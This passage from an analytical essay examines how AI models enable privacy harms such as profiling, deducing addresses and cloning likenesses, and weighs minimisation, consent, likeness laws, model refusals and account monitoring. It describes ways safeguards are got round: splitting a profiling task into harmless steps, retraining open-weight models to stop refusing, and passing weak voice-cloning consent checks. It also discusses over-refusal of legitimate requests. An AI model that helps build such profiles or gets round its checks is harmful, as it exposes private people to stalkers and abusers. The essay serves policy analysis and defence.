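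Rules on use can be enforced only if somebody notices the use. Nobody sees what a stalker types into a model at home, and punishing the stalker afterwards cannot make the nurse's address secret again. People can also find new uses for a large database. Clearview mainly promotes its search engine as a police tool, but noyb says companies such as Walmart and Bank of America used it too. A law that regulated only use would let Clearview build its database and then have to judge each search.

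Solove himself has defended limits on collection. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), he and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping, the automated bulk copying of web pages, conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including minimisation and purpose limitation. In their view, a company is not entitled to copy personal data just because it is on a public page. They do not find all scraping equally objectionable, however, and acknowledge that it also makes web search, archives and valuable research possible.

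The 2024 article objects to judging data by their category, and *The Great Scrape* objects to a practice that creates risks whatever the category, so the two works can be reconciled. Together they support strict limits on a company that copies billions of faces and much lighter ones on a forum that keeps comments where their authors posted them. A forum could also keep its archive open to readers but block bulk copying. This would restore some practical obscurity against a company that wants every account, but would help less against one person whose agent opens the nurse's comments a page at a time.

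## Consent: whose permission covers a combination?

Consent lets people decide how their personal data is used, whereas minimisation leaves that decision to the organisations that hold it. If asked, the hypothetical nurse would have refused to let anyone work out her address from her gardening comments or turn her holiday photo into a sexual picture. But she agreed to publish both, and companies that use public material often treat that agreement as permission for much more.

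### Publication, training and output

A person can agree to the publication of an item, to its use in training a model, or to its use in producing a particular output. Each agreement involves different people and gives a different chance to back out. For the nurse's holiday photo, they look like this:

| What she might agree to | Who would have to ask her | What she could do if she changed her mind |
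|---|---|---|
| Publication of the photo | Whoever posts it | Take it down, although copies may remain |
| Its use in training a model | The developer, or whoever compiles the training data | Object before training, since removing one photo's influence afterwards is hard |
| Its use in making a new picture of her | The person who requests the picture and the company that runs the model | Refuse the next request |

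Meta let Europeans object to training on their public posts but did not ask them first, and Grok edited photos of women who had only posted them. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, find that data protection law also allows collection by default. Most privacy laws descend from principles that American officials proposed in the early 1970s for government records. Those principles assume that the record-keeper has a good reason to collect data, and they regulate how it does so. Purpose limitation should stop a company from freely reusing the data to train an AI system, but King and Meinhardt expect it to have a limited effect on AI development.

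People who post on an open page have not necessarily accepted every use a reader might think of, especially one that did not exist when they posted. There is still a reasonable case for treating publication as broad permission, because people who post publicly expect strangers to look, and a search engine could not exist if it had to ask every author.

### Children's photos in LAION-5B

In 2024 Human Rights Watch found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned image links that developers have used to train image models. One photo shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. Its caption and embedded information give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Children or their relatives had posted some of the photos on personal blogs and sharing sites, in some cases a decade before LAION-5B existed. The newborn was too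 young to consent, and her family could not have consented to a collection that did not yet exist. Obscurity had also protected many of the photos, since few people had seen them and they did not seem to turn up in online searches.

Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the collection. At least one in 35 showed an identifiable Brazilian child, a rate so high that the researchers must have been looking for such photos. Human Rights Watch calls its count a likely undercount, which is surely right, but scaling it up would not give a reliable total for the whole collection.

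LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, confirmed the finding and promised to remove the photos. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection. The advice has some merit because LAION-5B contains links to photos, so people who follow a link after the photo is deleted will not find it. But a child who follows the advice has to undo a relative's decision to post the photo.

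LAION had already withdrawn the whole collection in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 such links removed. The new version did not change models already trained on the original.

Human Rights Watch also reports that classmates harassed at least 85 Brazilian girls by making sexual deepfakes from the girls' social media photos. The classmates supplied those photos to the tools, so removing the girls' photos from a training set would not have stopped them. Human Rights Watch argues that photos of real Brazilian children help models produce realistic images of Brazilian children. That may be true of thousands of photos together, but any one child's photo probably adds almost nothing. Refusing consent to training therefore gives an individual little protection against fabricated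 images, although a child may still reasonably object to being in the collection.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

Even if every site asked separately for consent to publication, training and output, people would still have to understand what they were agreeing to. Solove (2013) argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that many privacy harms arise when different organisations aggregate data over time, so a person cannot weigh the risk of one disclosure without knowing what others will later combine with it. When the nurse mentioned the flood at the end of her road, she could not take into account the comments about her daughter's school that she had yet to write.

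Solove called the problem a dilemma because lawmakers who take the obvious step of banning risky uses of data for people's own good also take away the freedom that consent exists to protect. Some people are glad to trade their data for discounts or their location for a useful service.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues from his own experience that knowledge does not solve the problem. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell or share details of his life on Facebook. To judge a single company, he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and examine its algorithms and all the data they use, then do the same for thousands of others. A 2008 study he cites estimated that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year.

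One objection is that people validly agree to many things whose results they cannot foresee, including surgery. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, point out that before a patient signs a form to join a risky trial, expert reviewers have already decided that the likely benefits justify the risks. Online, a click is often the only check, and it makes almost any use of the data permissible.

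Solove's proposal would add some of the missing checks. The law would treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving companies only a weak licence that a regulator could overrule. A company would have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risk. Under those duties, a forum probably could not use a ticked box to justify selling its archive to a firm that identifies anonymous posters. But the duties apply only to organisations that obtain consent, so they would not cover a stranger who reads the nurse's comments on the open web.

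### What other people disclose

Refusing consent would not protect even someone who foresaw every use of her data, because companies can learn about her from people who agreed. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". To identify pregnant customers, for example, the American retailer Target studied the purchases of the few women who had joined its baby shower registry, found what was distinctive about those purchases, and looked for the same habits in everyone else's records.

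In an invented example, a town has 10,000 shoppers, 5% of whom have a certain illness. A company asks all of them whether they have it, and 1,000 answer, of whom 50 are ill and 950 are healthy. The company finds that 40 of the 50 ill people buy a particular product, compared with 95 of the 950 healthy ones. It then looks at the 9,000 shoppers who did not answer, assuming they behave like those who did.

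| Shoppers who did not answer | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 8,550 | 5% |
| Those who buy the product | 360 | 855 | 30% |
| Those who also buy a second, equally telling product | 288 | about 86 | 77% |

The last row assumes that, among the ill and among the healthy, buying one product does not make a person more likely to buy the other. If the company flags everyone who buys both products, 77% of the people it flags are ill, and it flags 64% of all the people who are ill, though they chose not to mention their illness.

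If one of the 1,000 had also kept quiet, the company would have found almost the same pattern. Refusal protects people only when so many refuse that the pattern becomes unreliable. With 100 answers, the company would have only about five ill people to learn from. The method also works less well if people who keep quiet behave differently from those who answer. If only 40% of the silent ill shoppers bought the first product, the 30% in the table would fall to 17%.

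Target had to find its own minority of customers whose data revealed the pattern, but a language model has already learned many such patterns from other people's writing. GPT-4 could infer that the commuter who complained about a hook turn was in Melbourne because other people had described hook turns there. The result would have been the same if the commuter had refused consent to training.

King and Meinhardt also conclude that individual rights cannot deal with harms that build up across a whole society. They still want companies to collect data only from people who opt in, and they want intermediaries that would apply a person's preferences automatically. Solove doubts that software can make these choices because they depend on context, and he warns that constant requests for consent teach people to click without thinking. The shopper example suggests a better argument for opting in than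 individual control. Most people never change a default, so an opt-in rule would shrink the number of people from whom a company can learn, which would protect people who do not opt in. The rule would not help with patterns that models have already learned.

### Asking the person whose voice or face it is

Permission can also cover the output, so that a company needs a person's agreement before its model imitates her, whatever was in the training data. She could then judge each proposed use of a photo instead of having to foresee them all.

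In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings, and the products checked for permission in different ways.

| Product | What it required |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration by the user |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent |
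| Resemble AI | A live recording |

The person making the clone ticks the consent checkbox, and a fraudster has no reason to answer honestly. A recorded statement at least requires something in the speaker's own voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four products lacked basic protection. Gülen (2025), in *Consumer Reports*, counts five with safeguards that users could get round, and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes weaknesses in all six. The counts differ mainly because a weak check can be counted as protection, since it is better than none, or as a failure, since a determined user can get past it. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken statement each time, which an old recording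 of the speaker would be unlikely to contain.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify, one of the companies, still lets users simply declare that they have the right to use a voice. It also alleges that a newer step, in which someone reads out a script, does not establish that the speaker agreed. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the document in July for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. Speechify also offers licensed voices of celebrities, including Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow, so companies can evidently get permission for an output when the person is famous enough to negotiate a licence.

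OpenAI built a much stronger check into its Sora video app, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025). To appear in videos, a user made a short recording of herself in the app, which confirmed her identity and captured her face and voice. She then chose whether only she, people she approved, mutual followers or everyone could use her likeness. She could see every video that included her, even other users' drafts, and could delete the videos or withdraw her permission.

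The check did not cover everyone. In October 2025 the actor Bryan Cranston objected that Sora had produced his likeness without his agreement, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. OpenAI had also allowed videos of historical figures, who cannot record themselves, and it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. A living user who opened her likeness to everyone still could not foresee the particular videos people would make, though she could remove them afterward.

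OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). The product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that it might return. According to a summary, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes film tools, but the terms were not settled. Someone who recorded her face so that friends could put her in short clips has not agreed to appear in a film studio's software, so a new owner would have to ask her again.

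### Laws that require permission for a likeness

Sora's rules bound only people who used Sora, but likeness laws can also bind companies that would not otherwise ask for permission. Three examples show how far lawmakers had gone by the end of 2025.

| Law | Stage by the end of 2025 | Who may sue | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's bill on digital imitations | Draft, with a planned start on 31 March 2026 | The person imitated, or heirs for 50 years after death | Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is seriously harmful misinformation |
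| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | The person imitated or heirs, and a record company on behalf of its exclusive artist | News, comment, satire and parody, as far as the US Constitution protects them |
| US NO FAKES bill | Before both chambers of Congress since April 2025 | The person imitated or heirs, and some holders of exclusive rights | News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, but not for sexually explicit imitations |

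The NO FAKES bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

These laws cover some harms that bans on sexual images miss. The Danish draft targets realistic imitations published without the person's agreement, which would include the portrait of Amani Al-Khatahtbeh without her hijab. Exceptions for parody and satire matter in a law this broad, because without them a politician could use it to remove unflattering satire. But many users who asked Grok to put women in bikinis would have called it a joke, and a court would have to decide whether a joke at a private person's expense counts as parody.

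The ELVIS Act also allows lawsuits against companies that distribute tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The Consumer Federation of America accuses Speechify of violating the act. That primary purpose will be hard to prove against a general voice-cloning service, which can argue that most customers clone their own voices. These provisions would have done little to protect the nurse's father, because a fraudster who already risks prison for theft is unlikely to be deterred by a civil suit over her voice.

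### Permission to deduce a fact

A company that uses someone's face or voice knows whose permission it needs. When it deduces a fact about someone, it may not know what to ask until it has made the deduction, and by then it is too late for the person to refuse. The company can still ask whether it may keep or share the result. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people would answer in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*

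Researchers recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that drew inferences from their chat histories and showed the messages behind each inference. Participants rated 215 inferences. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, against 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. This is a problem for consent in advance, since the inferences that people mind most are often the ones they did not expect. Participants did not welcome every accurate inference either. Of the 166 they considered accurate, they judged 23 not worth the system knowing. One participant accepted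 that an inference about her planning habits was true but could not see why the system would need it.

The participants also rated how comfortable they would be with different recipients using each inference.

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
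| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Unlike the survey by Chen and colleagues, this study changed the recipient but kept the facts the same. Comfort fell by more than a point when the information left the company the user had chosen to deal with. This fits contextual integrity well, but the recipient and purpose changed together, so the study cannot show which mattered more.

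The sample was small, young and very familiar with AI, and people who dislike being profiled would probably not volunteer to upload their chats. The inferences also came from private conversations with a company, not from public posts. The study did not test how participants would feel about a stranger with a grudge making such inferences, though they would presumably be even less comfortable with that.

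Monteiro and colleagues suggest that companies show users each inference and its evidence, let them reject, correct or restrict it, and ask again before sharing it with anyone else. This could work for a chatbot provider, which knows who its user is and can ask her. On the open web, a researcher who wanted the nurse's permission to link her comments to her name might have to identify her before he could ask. A rule that required permission for every true deduction would also stop reporters from working out things that powerful people want to hide.

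## Refusals by the model: what they catch and miss

Refusal can work at the point where someone tries to combine the data, when the person it describes has no say. The hypothetical nurse may never learn that a stranger is interested in her gardening comments, but the stranger has to submit them to a model if he wants it to study them, and the developer can train the model to decline. However, the model usually gets just a request and some text, with no reliable information about who is asking or why.

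### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 prohibits them from disclosing private or sensitive details about anyone, including details already on the web. The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither a user nor a company that builds an app on the model can switch it off.

What counts as private depends partly on context, and OpenAI explains the rule mostly through examples. A model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal one. It should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details. It should not compile the home addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who works at a fictional company, Acme, even if those details have leaked online. The same answers would follow from contextual integrity, because estate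 agents publish their phone numbers so that strangers will call, while employees give their addresses to an employer for different reasons.

The privacy rule doesn't mention aggregation. One example comes close. In the bad answer about Acme, the model works through several public sources to build a file on each employee, but the file is objectionable mainly because it contains items such as home addresses. The rule leaves open whether a model should refuse to build a file from facts that would each be acceptable alone.

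Another OpenAI rule favours compliance. Models should translate, summarise, classify and reformat material that the user supplies, even if it contains personal data. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, and refusing would be a mistake. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a transformed copy. That is convincing for the directory, because the user already has the phone numbers. It is much less convincing for the nurse's comments, because a stranger could read all of them without working out which road she lives on. OpenAI also tells models not to infer the missing parts of disallowed content, but comments about clay soil are not disallowed, so it is unclear which rule governs a request to summarise what the comments reveal about their author.

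OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which could include building a profile from harmless facts. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. However, when OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest rules, it now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, but an exposed address is a physical danger to someone hiding from a violent former partner. Under the new version, models also must not get round a prohibition by delegating the work. That should stop a model from handing parts of a forbidden profile to other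 models, but it doesn't cover a person who divides up the work before involving the model.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh against each other, along with access to information. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, which binds customers, prohibits tracking a person's location without consent and obtaining private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. Neither passage mentions aggregation, and the ban on obtaining private information applies more clearly to stolen data than to a file of public facts.

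### How often models refused in tests

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so measured behaviour matters more than the rules. Chen and colleagues recorded how often models from 2025 or earlier declined to profile the 30 academics in their study. In deep-research mode, a product searches many pages by itself and writes a report. A dash means the study gives no figure for that combination.

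| Model | No web access | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep-research mode | Inside the researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |

Except for the agent and Gemini's deep-research mode, the models refused only when they had almost nothing to reveal. Without web access, no model got more than 7% of its facts right. With search, GPT-4o got 71% right and never refused. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a guardrail for such requests, which is a fair reading of the results with search.

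The column without web access is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues count every run in which the model declines to answer as a refusal, but a model may decline because it has never heard of the academic. That would also explain why the refusals disappeared once the model could look the person up.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a refusal can come from a product rather than the model inside it. Google's deep-research mode refused all 30 requests, perhaps because of a filter or instruction that applies only there. The same model refused none with ordinary search and reasoning, and only one in the researchers' agent, which does much the same job as a deep-research product.

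In other studies, too, it is hard to tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to answer. Lermen and colleagues report that their agent gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists they tried, but they count "refusals or abstentions" together, so anywhere from none to all 22 could be refusals. In the test on Californian photos by Luo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 gave a usable address for only 16% of the pictures, and some of the missing answers were refusals. About three in ten of the addresses it gave were within the legal distance of 1,850 feet, compared with fewer than a quarter for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more often. Claude therefore probably withheld some correct locations, although it may also have skipped the hardest pictures.

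Newer models still answer questions of this kind. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, who had written each of thousands of anonymous conference reviews. It named the right person for 55% of them, so it refused at most 45% of the requests.

Refusals have a better record against fabricated sexual images. By July 2026, for example, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots both declined to put a woman in swimwear. The photo and the instruction arrive together, so the model can judge the harm before producing anything. Refusals still depend on whether the developer is willing to train them, as the Grok images of January 2026 showed. They also depend on what the developer considers harmful, so a chatbot that refuses to undress a woman may still remove her hijab.

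### When every step looks harmless

A request that leads to inference harm may look ordinary. People routinely ask models to summarise posts, search the web and compare descriptions. Someone can divide harmful work into steps like these, and a check on any one step may find nothing wrong because the harm arises only when the results are combined.

Chen and colleagues tested a stricter instruction by telling four models to refuse privacy-related tasks, then sending them the requests their agent makes when profiling someone. There were four kinds of request, with 389 to 586 of each. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and kind of request. In the other, GPT-4o failed to complete about 7% of the requests, which may overstate the effect because the researchers counted unreadable output as a successful defence. They argue that existing guardrails mostly screen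 for particular items of personal data, whereas the danger comes from combining information.

The test covers only refusals prompted by an extra instruction. Developers can also train a model to refuse using thousands of examples, and a model trained to recognise when a profile is being built might do better than one given only an instruction. The four models are also from 2025 or earlier.

People can't easily get a model to refuse to profile them either. Chen and colleagues added text to a person's web page to distract the agent or feed it invented facts, which worked in at most 0.23% of attempts. Some of this resistance is deliberate, since OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions on a web page as information with no authority. This protects users from malicious pages written to take over their assistant, but it also means that a model doesn't have to follow a notice someone puts on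 their own page asking not to be profiled.

The Hacker News attack consists of the same sort of ordinary work, which helps explain why Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about safeguards in the models. Their experiment on the scientists also supports a less pessimistic view. They asked an agent outright to identify each scientist, without dividing up the work to get past safeguards, and it offered a name for a third of them. A model that reliably refused such direct requests would stop people with a grudge and no technical knowledge, though not a skilled attacker. Practical obscurity never stopped a determined investigator either, but it made identifying people take effort, and refusals could restore some of that effort.

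### Watching the account as well as the request

A common reply to this pessimism is that the developer can look at everything an account does. OpenAI leaves much of the work of preventing misuse to measures outside the model, including monitoring for unusual activity, blocking particular requests and acting on reports, because the model often lacks the context to judge.

Weak signs of misuse add up over many requests. Suppose a crude alarm goes off for 5% of requests from someone who profiles strangers and 1% of requests from an ordinary user. If the company flags accounts that set off a certain number of alarms, it will usually flag the profiler after fewer requests. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the alarms are independent.

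| Requests from the account | Alarms needed for a flag | Profilers flagged | Ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 6 | 94% | 1.6% |

The same poor alarm catches nearly all profilers after 200 requests. After ten, which might be enough to find one person, it misses most profilers and flags a tenth of ordinary users. Monitoring should therefore work much better against a business that identifies people in bulk than against a former partner looking for one woman.

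Even with the good result, if one account in a thousand belongs to a profiler and every account sends 200 requests, the company flags about 17 ordinary users for each profiler. Its staff would have to review the flagged accounts before closing any, which means reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

The amount of computing an account uses is a possible but weak signal. Chen and colleagues' agent used about 565,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to profile one academic with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model used about 3,600 when it simply answered with search and reasoning. But programming agents also process very large amounts of text, so heavy use alone does not prove misuse.

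Websites can also watch for bulk access and limit how quickly anyone copies posts. An attacker searching for one person among 89,000 Hacker News accounts first needs the posts from all of them. But a limit strict enough to stop someone from reading a single person's history would also stop ordinary readers.

Monitoring also works only if the company is willing to act on what it finds. Chen and colleagues describe AI search tools that kept showing people's profiles, including phone numbers, after the original posts had been deleted. A simple privacy filter should catch phone numbers. When the researchers reported the problems to the platforms, some never replied and others only confirmed receipt. Two asked for details, and one of those indicated that it intended to address the issue.

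### What refusing costs

A model that refused every question about a named person would protect the nurse but also fail many people with good reasons to ask. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord has lost cases against previous tenants. Someone about to meet a dating app match may want to check that their match's name and job are real. Journalists often need compiled files like the one reporters sought from the FBI in the *Reporters Committee* case.

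The study by Chen and colleagues contains an accidental example of over-refusal. GPT-4o, running inside the agent, refused to profile 9 of the 30 academics. All 30 had agreed to take part, but the model had no way of knowing this. Later volunteers benefited from the profiling. Three-quarters found information that somebody had published without their consent, and 80% supported the audit. The researchers used its evidence to help volunteers file erasure requests, and publishers removed the original pages and later copies. A model that refused to profile the volunteers would have prevented them from finding out how exposed they were.

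OpenAI treats a needless refusal as a failure. If a user's purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, its models should usually assume good intentions and help. They should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible because a dishonest person would lie, but it means the answer depends mostly on what information the user wants and very little on who the user is.

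Refusing legitimate requests does the most harm to victims of abuse. A woman who has left a violent partner may ask for his address to check whether he has moved close to her, and he may ask for hers to find her. A model can't verify either story. Refusing both is the safer policy, because answering him could get her killed, while she can still go to the police, a court or a victim support organisation. However, those services may be slow or may have already failed her.

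In OpenAI's example of the mayor, the model withholds her personal number but still helps the user contact her office, which points to a better policy than refusing to discuss individuals at all. Similarly, a model could help a tenant find court judgments and licences that concern a landlord's business without revealing where the landlord's children go to school. It could also check the name a date has given the user, which is less intrusive than finding a name someone has chosen to withhold. The policy would protect the nurse, who gave the gardening forum no name, but it would sometimes obstruct good journalism, for instance when a reporter suspects that an official is running an anonymous account to attack critics.

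### Other services and downloadable models

Anyone who gets a refusal from one service can try another. Suppose five services each refuse 95% of requests to identify a private person, independently of one another. The chance that at least one complies with a given request is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Refusals by real services are not independent. If the services all learned to refuse from similar examples, they would tend to refuse the same requests, and the chance that any of them complies could be closer to 5%. But one lax service makes the strictness of the others almost irrelevant to someone willing to keep trying. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 refused none of the 30 requests, with or without search. Refusals by the stricter companies would still matter to people who act on impulse and give up after the first refusal.

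After releasing an open-weight model, the developer has no user accounts to monitor and can't correct the copies people already have. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing. The developer's best opportunity to prevent harm is therefore before release, when it can leave certain material out of the training data, as Stability AI did with sexual images. No comparable material can be left out to prevent inference harm, because those inferences depend on the general knowledge and reading ability that make a language model useful. For example, a model can place a commuter in Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn, and it can connect comments to a person by comparing texts.

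Open-weight models gave attackers worse results in 2025. With Qwen3, which anyone can download, the agent found about a fifth as many facts per person as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs only on Google's computers, and a larger share of those facts were wrong. Developers have since released much stronger open-weight models, so this gap does little to protect posts that will stay online for years.

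Someone who profiles strangers with a downloaded model still depends on other companies for the facts, since the models got almost nothing right without web access. Search engines and forums can therefore limit what that person collects, even if the model never refuses. They can't limit fabrication this way. A man who already has the nurse's holiday photo and the fundraiser video can make a sexual picture or a cloned voice on his own computer without contacting anyone. Outsiders can intervene only at the sites where he might find a suitable model, or after he sends the result to somebody else.
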